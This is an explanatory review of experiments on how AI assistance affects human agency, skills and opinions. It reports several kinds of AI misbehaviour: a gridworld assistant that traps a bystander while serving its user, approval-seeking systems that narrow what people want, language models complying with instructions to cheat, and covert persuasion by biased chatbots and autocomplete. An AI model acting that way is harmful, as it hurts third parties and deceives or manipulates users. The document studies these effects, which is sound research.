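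In one grid, the user starts in a corner behind some boxes and the bystander is in a hallway. The assistant learned to push a box out of the user's way and into a position that trapped the bystander, though it could have helped the user just as much by moving aside. It trapped the bystander under four different versions of the objective, including a simple count of the places the user could reach. In another grid, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four turns, and it did so more and more as training went on. The assistant was given no reason to harm the bystander, but her power didn't count towards its score.

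The researchers then made 110 variations by moving the keys and goals. The bystander lost power in 106 of them, including some where the two people had different goals. Every variation had the same walls, boxes and starting positions, so this figure is not an estimate of how often helpful machines harm bystanders. Yang and colleagues say that the effect requires a bottleneck, such as a hallway that only one person can pass through at a time. Bottlenecks are common in ordinary life, however. The father has a limited number of free afternoons, and an agent that fills them to give his daughter more choices leaves fewer for him.

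As a remedy, the researchers had the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. This raised the bystander's empowerment in about half of the 106 problem layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also earned more reward, but the user earned significantly less than when the assistant served only her. Whether her loss is acceptable depends on what she was entitled to, and she may have had no claim to a route that required shutting someone else in a hallway.

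Heitzig and Potham would combine people's power differently, in a way that favours whoever has least:

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

The sum runs over all the people affected, and ξ (xi) sets how much extra weight the formula gives to those with the least power. If ξ = 1 and the daughter and her father start with 1 bit each, the sum is ½ + ½ = 1, so *P* is 0. Suppose the agent then raises her power to 2.7 bits but reduces his to nothing. Adding their scores would count this as an improvement, from 2 bits to 2.7. In Heitzig and Potham's formula, the sum becomes about 0.15 + 1, and *P* falls to about −0.2. No further gain for her could bring *P* back to 0, because his term alone is now 1.

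With ξ = 3, even unlimited gains to seven other people couldn't make up for one person losing their last bit. Heitzig and Potham concede that this may seem extreme, but defend it as a form of minimal individual rights. This works well for the father, who shouldn't lose his last say over his own week so that his family can have more options. It is less attractive if the person about to lose a bit is the last farmer who can choose whether to pollute the river. The formula counts how many goals people can attain, and doesn't distinguish choices they have a right to from choices they don't.

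### When the AI shapes what people intend

None of these models makes a person's goals depend on what the machine does. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, start by assuming that goals do depend on it. They use "agency" to mean the continuing availability of good options that a person can pursue, which is narrower than setting ends and acting on them. They dispute the common view that an AI system is safe if it does what people intend.

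They argue that this view treats intentions as if they came from outside the system, when they come partly from people's surroundings, which increasingly include AI. A system that aims for approval can succeed by finding better solutions to people's problems, or by influencing people until their wants are simpler and easier to predict. The second is often easier. Because the person sincerely approves of the result, the system has stayed faithful to her intent throughout. She might not notice that she has lost control, since people can feel in control when they aren't.

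Mitelut and colleagues illustrate the argument with simulated choices among four options. The first always yields a reward of 1, the second yields 4 a quarter of the time, the third yields 10 a tenth of the time, and the fourth yields 100 once in a hundred. All four average 1, so there is no reason to prefer any of them. An AI watches a person choose at random and keeps a running estimate of each option's value, but it ranks the third option highest 31% of the time and the fourth only 18%. The estimates for riskier options vary more, so some of those options rank highest more often than they should.

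The next simulation first runs without an AI. A person chooses among four equally good options for 10,000 rounds while the value she places on each drifts at random, and she generally keeps choosing all four. The researchers then add an AI that recommends the option it estimates she values most, and each recommendation slightly raises the value she places on that option. Although this increase is only 1/200 the size of the random drift, she ends up choosing one option almost exclusively. Her total reward is also higher than without the AI, so anyone judging the system by her satisfaction would call it a success.

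An AI that knew only a person's original values, and never updated them, still narrowed her choices, but more slowly. A hard limit on how far the AI could shift any value preserved the options, a result the paper calls trivial.

The nudges, though tiny, can add up to a substantial effect if they are consistent and nothing undoes them. Random pushes mostly cancel out, so 10,000 of them typically move a value about as far as 100 pushes in one direction. The nudges all favour whichever option is ahead. If the same option stays ahead throughout, 10,000 nudges, each 1/200 the size of a push, add up to 50 pushes, or half the typical drift.

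Outside the simulation, other influences often undo these nudges. People get bored, listen to friends and become disappointed with old favourites. If each round also moved a value 1% of the way back to where it began, the nudges could never add up to more than half of one random push, while random drift would typically amount to about seven pushes. The AI's influence would then be hard to detect. So the simulation shows that small influences can narrow a person's choices if they persist and nothing corrects them, but it doesn't show that either condition holds for real users. It also assumes that a recommendation makes people value an option more.

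The simulation doesn't test the paper's strongest claim either, which is that systems faithful to human intent will converge on reducing agency because that is the easiest way to succeed. The simulated AI recommends what the person seems to like rather than searching for the easiest way to succeed, and the narrowing is a side effect of how the researchers set up her values.

To prevent the loss of human agency, Mitelut and colleagues want AI systems to assess how each action affects people's future options, separately from its other benefits, with a penalty for any option that gets worse. A reader commenting on an online summary of *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* objected that people already value having good options, so an AI that learned human values properly would learn to protect them. A co-author replied that human values are flexible and that agency needs priority over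 other values. The reply has some force, because an AI that can change what people value can also change how much they value having a choice. But the proposed solution has a similar weakness, because people would be delegating the decision about how much to delegate. Mitelut and colleagues think AI systems will increasingly have to judge for themselves what preserves human agency, since the consequences will be too complex for people to follow.

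Under Heitzig and Potham's measure, the person in the last simulation would have lost no power if all four options are still there and she could take up any of them. Mitelut and colleagues would say that she has lost most of her agency, because she no longer seriously considers three of the four. Someone who settles into a favourite café has also stopped considering the others, but few people would call that a loss of agency. The narrowing would be more worrying if the person couldn't go back to the other options even after the recommendations stopped, or if she would have objected to the nudging had she known about it.

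## Experiments on what delegating does to the person who delegates

Handing a task to AI may change the person as well as the result, because people get bored, feel guilty and forget how to do things, unlike the simulated people in formal models. Experimenters look for such changes by randomly assigning people to use AI or work without it. If the groups are large enough, they should be alike in most other ways, so a later difference between them probably comes from using the AI.

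Most of these experiments give everyone the same task and only some people an assistant. Very few test the division of labour between ends and means by asking participants to state a goal and leave the rest to a machine. The closest test so far examines cheating at dice.

### Cheating with a dial

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid participants according to the die rolls they reported, from one cent for a 1 to six cents for a 6. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60. The sums are small, but cheating in this task predicts dishonesty elsewhere, such as dodging fares on public transport.

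In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 597 US adults to four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other three had to let a simple program do the reporting, and instructed it by writing rules, by choosing examples for it to learn from, or by setting a goal on a seven-position dial.

| How the rolls got reported | What a participant had to do to cheat | Honest participants |
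|---|---|---|
| In person | Enter a false number for a roll they had just seen | About 95% |
| By rules | Write a rule such as "if the roll is 2, report 6" | About 75% |
| By examples | Pick sample data in which the reports didn't match the rolls | About 50% |
| By goal | Turn the dial from "maximize accuracy" towards "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second experiment, with 801 people, delegating was optional. About half of those who had the option delegated, whichever method they had, and about the same proportion of them were honest as before. That comparison is weaker because people who meant to cheat may have been more eager to delegate.

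Köbis and colleagues hadn't expected the drop from 95% to 75%. Someone who writes "if 2, report 6" has spelled out the lie, so letting a program do the reporting seems to make some difference even when people specify the means themselves.

The 15% honesty rate among people using the dial is about what random settings would produce. The dial had one honest position and six that inflated the total, so someone who set it at random would have been honest 14% of the time. People may have seen a chance to cheat without having to admit it. Or they may have taken the dial as a question about priorities, chosen something in the middle, and never thought about lying.

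### Why not naming the means might matter

Köbis and colleagues favour the explanation that people recognised an opportunity to cheat and used it. Most people want to think of themselves as honest, which makes lying unpleasant even when nobody will find out. A rule that turns twos into sixes is hard to reconcile with that self-image. It is easier to ask for a profit, which seems respectable, and leave the program to infer that this requires false reports. The researchers also asked participants how guilty and responsible they felt, but the answers showed no clear pattern, so it is hard to tell whether people deliberately ignored the lie or didn't notice it.

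Either way, the result is a problem for the idea that people stay in charge by choosing the ends. Nearly everyone who reported without delegating was honest, so most of the people who turned the dial probably would not have entered the false numbers themselves, even though those numbers were the means to the end they chose.

Suppose the daughter who wants her widowed father to be less lonely tells her AI agent to get him as much help at home as possible. The application form asks how far he can walk. If she filled it in herself, she would write "to the corner shop", see that this might reduce his hours of help, and have to decide how much she minded. She would probably conclude that she wanted only as much help as he was entitled to. An agent following her original instruction might falsely write "a few steps" to get him more hours. Dewey thought that people discover the drawbacks of an end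 by working out the means, and one drawback they can discover is that the means involve dishonesty.

But people usually instruct AI agents in words, and the results for written instructions were milder. In a third study, 390 participants wrote instructions for a human agent and for a chatbot. By their own account, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, close to the figure for rules, and they asked for no more cheating from the chatbot than from the human. (Independent readers put the figure at 40%.) It isn't clear whether everyday requests are more like these instructions or more like the dial. "Report every roll as a six" names the means, whereas "get me the best deal you can" gives only a goal, as setting the dial to profit does.

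Human agents also complied less often than language models when told to cheat fully. They did so at most about 40% of the time, although refusing cost them money. The models complied about 95% of the time in the dice experiment and 60% in a similar experiment about declaring income for tax. Those models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates may not hold for current ones. But people can learn something about what they have asked for when a delegate refuses, and they lose that chance with a delegate who never does.

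After trying all three arrangements, 74% of participants said they would rather do such a task themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated.

### Autonomy, competence and relatedness

Few everyday tasks tempt people to lie so directly. To study what else delegating might do to people, many researchers start from self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed. It holds that people do well when they can meet three psychological needs, which are competence (feeling able to do things effectively), relatedness (feeling connected to other people) and autonomy. *Vibe Interventions* (2026) defines autonomy as the experience of acting willingly and endorsing what one does, rather than being controlled by outside forces.

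People can be autonomous in this sense without doing things themselves. A man who gladly gives his tax return to an accountant is acting autonomously, while one who does his own because his father would have despised him for hiring an accountant may not be. So the theory predicts that delegating will harm people when it leaves them feeling pressured, incapable or cut off from others, rather than in general.

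The theory also bears on which goals are worth reaching. In the late 1990s, Kennon Sheldon and Andrew Elliot asked students to list personal goals and say whether they pursued each one out of interest or conviction, or out of guilt or pressure. Students put more sustained effort into goals that fitted their interests and values, which made them more likely to succeed, and success at those goals satisfied them more. Sheldon and Elliot studied goals that students already had, so they can't rule out that happier students choose better-fitting goals. If the finding is right, though, an AI agent may do less for its user by completing ten errands she took on out of guilt than by helping with one thing she cares about.

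In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured all three needs in daily life. They paid 625 US ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for practical tasks, to stop using AI assistants, one group for two weeks and the other for one day. A browser extension blocked the main services.

Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the others by 0.10 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much people's scores vary. A fall of 0.10 would take someone from the middle of the range to a point where about 46% of people were less lonely.) They also met more people face to face. Some wrote that they had asked relatives for recipes, or colleagues for ideas, when they would normally have asked a chatbot. Their mood, general well-being and time spent working didn't change measurably.

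This effect is small, but it bears on delegation because people in the study mostly used AI to get things done, not for company. A daughter who asks a chatbot how long to boil a ham has delegated only a cooking question, but she has also lost a reason to ring her father, and she may have had only a few.

The results for the other two needs, competence and autonomy, are harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues found no significant difference in either when the two weeks ended. Two weeks later, when most people had gone back to AI, the two-week group scored 0.18 standard deviations higher on both. Some benefits may take time to appear. But these people had also just kept a demanding resolution, with $80 as a reward, and that alone could make them feel capable and in charge of their lives.

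### Motivation after the help stops

*AI can immediately boost worker productivity*, a *Fortune* article (Braun, 2025), describes four experiments by Suqing Wu and colleagues with 3,500 participants. The tasks included writing a Facebook post, an email and a performance review. Some people used ChatGPT for one task and then did another without it, while others did both unaided. Those who had used ChatGPT reported 11% lower intrinsic motivation (interest in doing something for its own sake) and 20% more boredom.

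Wu and colleagues think that people felt less connected to the work because AI took over the parts that involved thinking. Writing an email may also feel tedious simply because the previous task was easier. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could have some participants do the first task with a helpful human colleague instead of AI. If they were also bored afterwards, the boredom would come from losing help rather than from AI.

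By contrast, *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* cites reviews suggesting that AI can raise students' motivation. Timing may explain part of the disagreement, because a student can enjoy working with AI and still find the next unaided essay tedious. The effect may also depend on which part of the work people give up. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* reports that writers who played a passive role in the early, creative stage could end up less satisfied and produce worse work.

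### Learning less from the work

If delegating a task makes people less able to do it, they will find it harder to take the task back and may become worse at judging whether AI has done it well. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied this at the AI company Anthropic. They gave 52 experienced programmers two short tasks with Trio, a code library none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant, which was able to write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without help.

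The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations. That would put the average programmer with AI below about three-quarters of those without it. The AI group didn't finish significantly faster, because some of them spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. The score gap was widest on debugging, the skill people need to notice that AI-written code is wrong. Shen and Tamkin point out that programmers working without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

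Scores seemed to depend a great deal on how people used the assistant. Four participants had it write all their code, and they finished in 19.5 minutes on average but scored only 39%. Seven asked it only about concepts and fixed their own mistakes, and they took 22 minutes and scored 65%. However, the groups were tiny, and participants chose their own way of working, so the seven may have been more curious to begin with.

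*When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) describes a larger experiment with a similar result, in which nearly 1,000 high-school students practised maths with or without GPT-4. Unrestricted access raised practice grades by 48%, but in an exam without GPT-4, students who had this access scored 17% lower than those who had practised without it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that a GPT-4 tutor designed to support learning largely avoided this loss.

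These results don't establish that people generally learn less with AI. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combined 23 studies of programming and found no significant effect on learning. The average was a gain of 0.14 standard deviations, but the plausible range ran from a loss of 0.18 to a gain of 0.47. The effect may also depend on the kind of help. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on recommending exercises, described in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, people did better on their own immediately afterwards if the AI had explained its recommendation by contrasting it with an alternative than if it had explained only the recommendation.

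Losing a skill isn't always bad, either. A programmer who will use Trio once gains little by mastering it, and the daughter doesn't need to know how to search coach timetables. The loss matters if the person who delegated later wants to do the job themselves or has to judge someone else's work on it.

### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested whether people also stop trying. They ran three experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar that could give them the answers. The sidebar was then removed without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone. Participants who had been given GPT-5 solved 57% of these problems, compared with 74% for the others, and skipped 20%, compared with 11%.

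But the comparison had a flaw. The researchers dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to leave out people who couldn't do fractions, but participants with AI could pass by asking it for the answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it, so the AI group probably kept more people who were bad at fractions.

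To address this problem, Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a test at the start, before anyone had AI. The gap shrank, with people who had used AI solving 71% of the last three problems and the others solving 77%, a difference of about a fifth of a problem per person. Those who had used AI skipped 10% of the problems and the others skipped 7%, a difference that could easily be chance. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, people who had used AI again solved fewer problems (76% against 89%) and skipped more (8% against 1%). Together, the experiments give good evidence that people do somewhat worse right after losing the AI, and weaker evidence that they give up more readily.

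A study in Argentina found no such harm. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, asked 1,174 adults to answer an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem. AI made the answers much better, and most of those who used it pasted in some of its text word for word. Everyone then answered questions about the problem without AI. Participants with less education did slightly better (by 0.17 standard deviations) if they had used AI earlier, and those with more education did about the same either way.

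The two studies may disagree because participants in Argentina could do well on the later questions by remembering what the AI had told them. Those questions were about the problem they had just worked on, while the fractions in the other study were new each time. Yan and Gašević (2026) propose in *Agentivism* that people have learned something only when they can later explain it, adapt it and use it with less support. The Argentine questions tested only part of that.

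Pay may also explain some of the difference. Cruces and colleagues paid people more for better answers, including on the later questions. Liu and colleagues told participants that their pay wouldn't depend on getting anything right, so those who skipped a fraction problem may have lost the will to persist, or may just have wanted to finish. Repeating the fractions experiment with a bonus for each correct answer would help settle this.

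In both studies, people's later performance varied with how they had used the AI. In the second fractions experiment, those who mainly asked it for answers solved 65% of the last three problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%. Among the Argentines who got a lot of help, those who also spent longer on the task scored 0.73 standard deviations higher on the later questions than people who had made little effort and got little help. Those who hurried scored only 0.07 higher than that same group. As with the programmers, participants chose how to work, so those who took longer or asked for hints may already have been more conscientious.

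### Whose postcard is it?

The daughter's agent drafts messages to her father, and she approves them. Researchers who study cases like hers use the term psychological ownership, which *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) describes as the feeling that something is "mine", regardless of who legally owns it.

In one experiment, people sent postcards with the help of an AI writing assistant. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) explains that people whose whole message came from the AI felt little ownership of it, but didn't credit the AI as its author either. The researchers called this the AI ghostwriter effect. People felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text, but *Vibe Interventions* notes that personalising the text wasn't enough to make them feel it. So if the agent learns to sound like the daughter and to mention the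 bridge club, the message may please her father, but she may not feel that it is any more hers.

Doing some of the writing does seem to help. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* found that people feel more ownership of a story when they have written a longer prompt for it. They also feel more ownership of a text when they have worked the AI's suggestions into it by hand. And people seem to remember more of what they wrote themselves. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 students who wrote code with AI and 26 who wrote it without. The students who used AI got better marks, but in a later test 41% of them couldn't recall a single line of their program, compared with 4% of the others.

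In the postcard experiment, participants chose to send the greeting and the machine supplied only the wording, but that was enough to make the card feel less like theirs. People who supply only the end may therefore be content with the result but not regard it as their own work. This hardly matters for a complaint to the gas company, which many people would be glad to feel no attachment to. It matters more for a daughter's letter to her father, who may assume that she remembers what she wrote.

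### Feeling in control

Psychologists use "sense of agency" to mean the feeling of making something happen by one's own action. It is narrower than agency itself, which also includes setting ends. The simplest way to measure it is to ask people, as Köbis and colleagues did when they had participants rate how much control they felt over reporting the rolls and, separately, over the outcome.

Another method uses people's judgments of time. In a 2002 experiment, Patrick Haggard and colleagues had people press a key, which sounded a tone a quarter of a second later. People who pressed the key on purpose judged the press and the tone to be closer together than they were. When a magnetic pulse to the brain made the finger twitch instead, the two seemed further apart. People can't easily skew this measure by giving the answer they think the researcher wants. But psychologists dispute whether it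 detects a feeling of agency or only a belief that one event caused the other, and results from a quarter-second interval may not apply to a task that an agent carries out over three weeks.

Neither method shows whether someone is really in control. In 1999, Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley had pairs of people move a cursor together over pictures of small objects, stopping every so often. One member of each pair secretly worked for the researchers and sometimes forced the cursor to stop on a particular object. Real participants who had heard that object's name through headphones just beforehand were more inclined to say they had meant to stop there.

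An AI agent could easily produce the same illusion. *Balancing Performance and Human Autonomy With Implicit Guidance Agent* describes an experiment in which people pursued moving targets alongside software agents, including one meant to guide their plans without telling them. Participants then rated how the collaboration felt. Such ratings can show whether people found the guidance pleasant, but people who didn't notice it can't report how much it changed what they did.

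The opposite mismatch is also possible. The daughter may feel fully in charge as she taps "approve" on one booking after another, though she would have approved almost anything. Last spring she wrote a careful instruction that the agent must never book anything on the anniversary of her mother's death. She may feel nothing about that instruction now, but the agent still follows it every year.

A better test of control is to change what someone wants and see whether the outcome changes. An experimenter could privately ask half the participants to aim for a quiet holiday and half for a lively one, then have each person plan the holiday with an agent. If both groups ended up with the same beach resort, they had little control, even if they rated their control highly.

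People can also misjudge what they could do alone. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles first with optional AI help and then without it. For those who had used the AI, predictions of their unaided scores based on their earlier scores were too high. Similarly, the retired postman could learn very little from his agent's three years of excellent results about whether he could take back the river campaign.

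### Other people's goals

In online experiments that ask people to add fractions, the researcher sets the goal. Participants accept it for a few dollars, and it stops mattering to them when the session ends. If Sheldon and Elliot are right that people try harder at goals that fit their values, someone who skips a fraction problem might still persist for years with a garden or a novel. But delegating could also do more harm when the goal is a person's own. A participant loses nothing by ceasing to care about a fraction problem, whereas someone who lets an agent take over her novel might lose interest in something that used to organise her life.

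When researchers assign the goal, they also can't tell whether a participant was right to quit. In the fractions experiment, a skipped problem counts as a lack of persistence. But in ordinary life, part of governing oneself is dropping goals that turn out not to be worth the trouble, and researchers can't observe this when participants aren't able to replace the assigned goal with a better one.

The other limitation is that most of the evidence covers only minutes to weeks, as *When AI performs, what remains?* notes. The paper adds that a drop in performance straight after AI is removed may reflect lower motivation or the sudden change in conditions rather than lost skill. Researchers can follow people for longer if they give up random assignment. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examined almost three years of maths results after ChatGPT appeared. In supervised tests, the odds of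 a correct answer fell by 25% on the kinds of question that AI answers easily, relative to other questions. That fits the short experiments, but other changes in teaching or in the students could have contributed.

The assistants in these studies also did less than current agents do. Most responded only when someone asked a question in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when using agents, which don't require users to think of questions.

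A more informative experiment would start with people who have an end of their own, such as learning Welsh or getting to know a grandchild. Some would get an agent that did as much as possible for them, and others one that helped only when asked. After a year, the researchers would check who still had that end, who had changed it and why, and who had dropped it without noticing.

Such an experiment would be hard to run with a third group that used no AI at all. In Shen and Tamkin's first trial run, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did in the next one, after a stricter warning. In Zhao and colleagues' study, 81% of those who finished the two-week break from AI kept to it, but the researchers blocked the websites and paid participants $40 a week. At that rate, a year without AI would cost about $2,000 per person.

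## Experiments on how AI changes what people want

In the experiments on fractions and computer code, researchers set the goal, and AI could affect only how people pursued it. In ordinary life, AI can also affect the goal. The bookkeeper who took up nursing on a chatbot's suggestion may have changed in several ways. He may have come to believe that hospitals are short of staff and formed the opinion that nurses deserve better pay. He made a choice when he enrolled, and he has a lasting goal, because he still wants to be a nurse a year later.

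These changes can happen separately. He could have believed everything the chatbot told him about hospitals and still stayed a bookkeeper, or he could have enrolled and dropped out by Christmas. Experimenters have mostly measured beliefs and opinions, partly because recording an opinion takes a minute, while finding out whether someone keeps a goal may take years. We can learn about people's ends from these results only if ends change in roughly the same way as opinions.

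### Beliefs and opinions

AI can change beliefs by supplying facts. In *Just the Facts* (2026), people discussed conspiracy theories with an AI whose instructions varied. A version that offered relevant facts and counterarguments, with no instruction to persuade, reduced belief by about 12 points, or 0.57 standard deviations. The researchers couldn't detect any difference between this version and one that aimed to persuade. A version that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument did clearly worse.

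People who give up a false belief because of good evidence still decide for themselves what to do, and probably decide better. But people may respond to bad evidence in much the same way. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and human experts try to change people's opinions on UK policies. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, typically talked for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The experts included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The experts chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

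The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, compared with a control group who chatted about something non-political. AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. Its advantage seems to come from the volume of text it produced. AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it.

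Participants could barely tell when a persuader was making things up, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. So some of the new opinions probably depended on claims that people would have rejected if they had checked them. This is a reason to doubt that those opinions were entirely their own.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. If the effect kept shrinking at that monthly rate, almost nothing would remain after ten months. The studies used different models, but together they suggest that most of the effect fades quickly and a small part may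 last.

Hackenburg and colleagues also measured how much of a £1 bonus participants chose to give to Save the Children. On average, talking to AI raised donations by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to a professional canvasser. Neither effect was detectable when participants faced a new donation decision four and a half months later, so there was no sign that the AI had made them more generous beyond the first choice.

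AI's effect on people's opinions isn't always a good guide to its effect on their actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues note earlier evidence that AI's effects on what people think and on what they do can be uncorrelated.

Moral judgments are closer to people's ends than views on policy are, and changes in them may not fade in the same way. Intelligibberish's *A Chatbot Changed People's Morals in One Conversation* (2026) describes a study in which 53 people discussed moral scenarios with a persuasive chatbot. Their judgments moved towards the chatbot's position, and moved further over the next two weeks. This would be important if it held up, but the study was small and followed people for only two weeks.

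### Steering that nobody notices

People who worry about unnoticed steering usually imagine a system that someone uses for other purposes and that influences them a little each time. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

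The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbot users don't have to sit through an openly persuasive conversation.

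A shift of one percentage point means that about one person in a hundred would answer differently. That is fairly reassuring for any one user, but less so for an election, where one point can decide a close result. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasive power AI shows in studies hasn't appeared in the real world. That counts against large effects, but a one-point shift would be very hard to find in election results.

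The small effect doesn't settle whether covert steering respects people's judgment. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. A chatbot that hides its purpose deceives someone even if it barely influences her, while an open conversation may influence her a lot and still leave her to judge the reasons.

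Personal goals also seem unlikely to resist as well as these political views did. The chatbot argued only when the policy came up, and few people discuss economic policy with a chatbot every day, whereas a woman whose agent organises her father's week deals with it about him all the time. The participants also had an existing view to defend, while the bookkeeper had no view about nursing. But he knew much more about his own life than most people know about economic policy, and after a few weeks on a ward he would have a much better idea of whether the suggestion was good.

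In the simulation by Mitelut and colleagues, tiny nudges narrowed a person's choices because nothing undid them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of the change in political opinions faded even after a much bigger push, which suggests that something was undoing it. But holding an opinion about a policy doesn't commit a person to anything. If the bookkeeper enrols in a nursing course in a burst of enthusiasm, he will soon have classmates, a uniform and a student loan, which could keep him in nursing after the enthusiasm has gone. A brief influence could therefore have a lasting effect on his ends if it came just before a decision that was hard to reverse.

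Researchers disagree about how much AI shifts opinions when nobody has told it to. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models told to argue for one side clearly shifted opinions, but ordinary informational conversations had no detectable effect. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), spoken conversations changed opinions even without instructions to persuade. The difference might come from the use of voice, the topics or the models.

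AI may also be better at making people less sure of a view than more sure. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations designed to weaken people's political views lowered their confidence for up to 21 days, but found no evidence that AI could strengthen views people already held. If personal goals work the same way, an assistant might talk people out of their goals more easily than it could deepen their commitment to them. They may not, since people hold many political views they have never acted on.

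### Writing with an assistant that takes sides

AI can also influence people without arguing with them. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues. Some had an assistant that suggested ways to complete their sentences that favoured one side. In a survey afterwards, their attitudes had moved towards that side.

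Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, and reports that it occurred even when people didn't accept the suggested text. Most participants noticed neither the bias nor the change in their own views. Half a point is an eighth of the scale's range, which is close to the immediate effect of AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, where the AI openly tried to persuade people.

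So covert influence isn't always weak. The results probably differ from Velez and colleagues' because everyone in the writing experiments was thinking hard about the issue and answered the survey straight afterwards. These experiments show what a biased assistant can do in one sitting, but not whether the effect lasts.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how such an assistant influences people. Writers accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. A writer can truthfully say she agrees with every sentence, but she might have agreed just as readily with different ones. Likewise, the daughter never saw the bereavement group, so her agent didn't have to change her mind about it.

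Search engines can have a similar effect. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people looked at mock search results pages. Those who saw an AI summary reported attitudes, intentions and support for policies that were closer to the summary's position. Placing the summary at the top of the page rather than in the middle increased the effect on attitudes, but not on intentions or policy support.

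Warnings seem to work better against open argument than against suggested text. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive, and *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a brief lesson also helped. But according to Particle.news, warning people about possible bias in the writing assistant made no meaningful difference. People who know that a chatbot is meant to persuade them can argue back, but this may be harder when the text is suggested as part of a sentence they are already writing.

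### Following personal advice

Personal advice is more likely than an opinion about the death penalty to change how someone spends the week. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of such advice at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. They recruited 2,302 people to represent the UK population. Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies.

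Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The rate stayed above 60% even when the stakes were high. Giving the chatbot personal information about the user raised the rate slightly, from 73.6% to 77.7%.

These figures are self-reported, and about 60% of the hobby group also said they had followed advice, so some people may count almost any suggestion they later happened to act on. Others may already have planned to do what the chatbot recommended. However, people were somewhat more likely to follow advice that surprised them, which suggests that the chatbot wasn't only confirming existing plans.

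The researchers found no sign that following the advice made people better off. Right after the conversation, those who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies. By the follow-up, well-being was about the same in both groups and roughly back to where it had started. Since both groups had talked to a chatbot, the trial can't show how AI advice compares with a friend's advice or with none. It is also a lot to expect one 20-minute conversation to improve someone's life for weeks.

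The trial measured choices without separating new ends from new means. A man who started leaving his phone in the kitchen because he wanted to sleep better would count among the 75%, though he had only adopted a new means. A man whom the chatbot persuaded to stop caring about promotion would also count, and he may have changed one of his ends.

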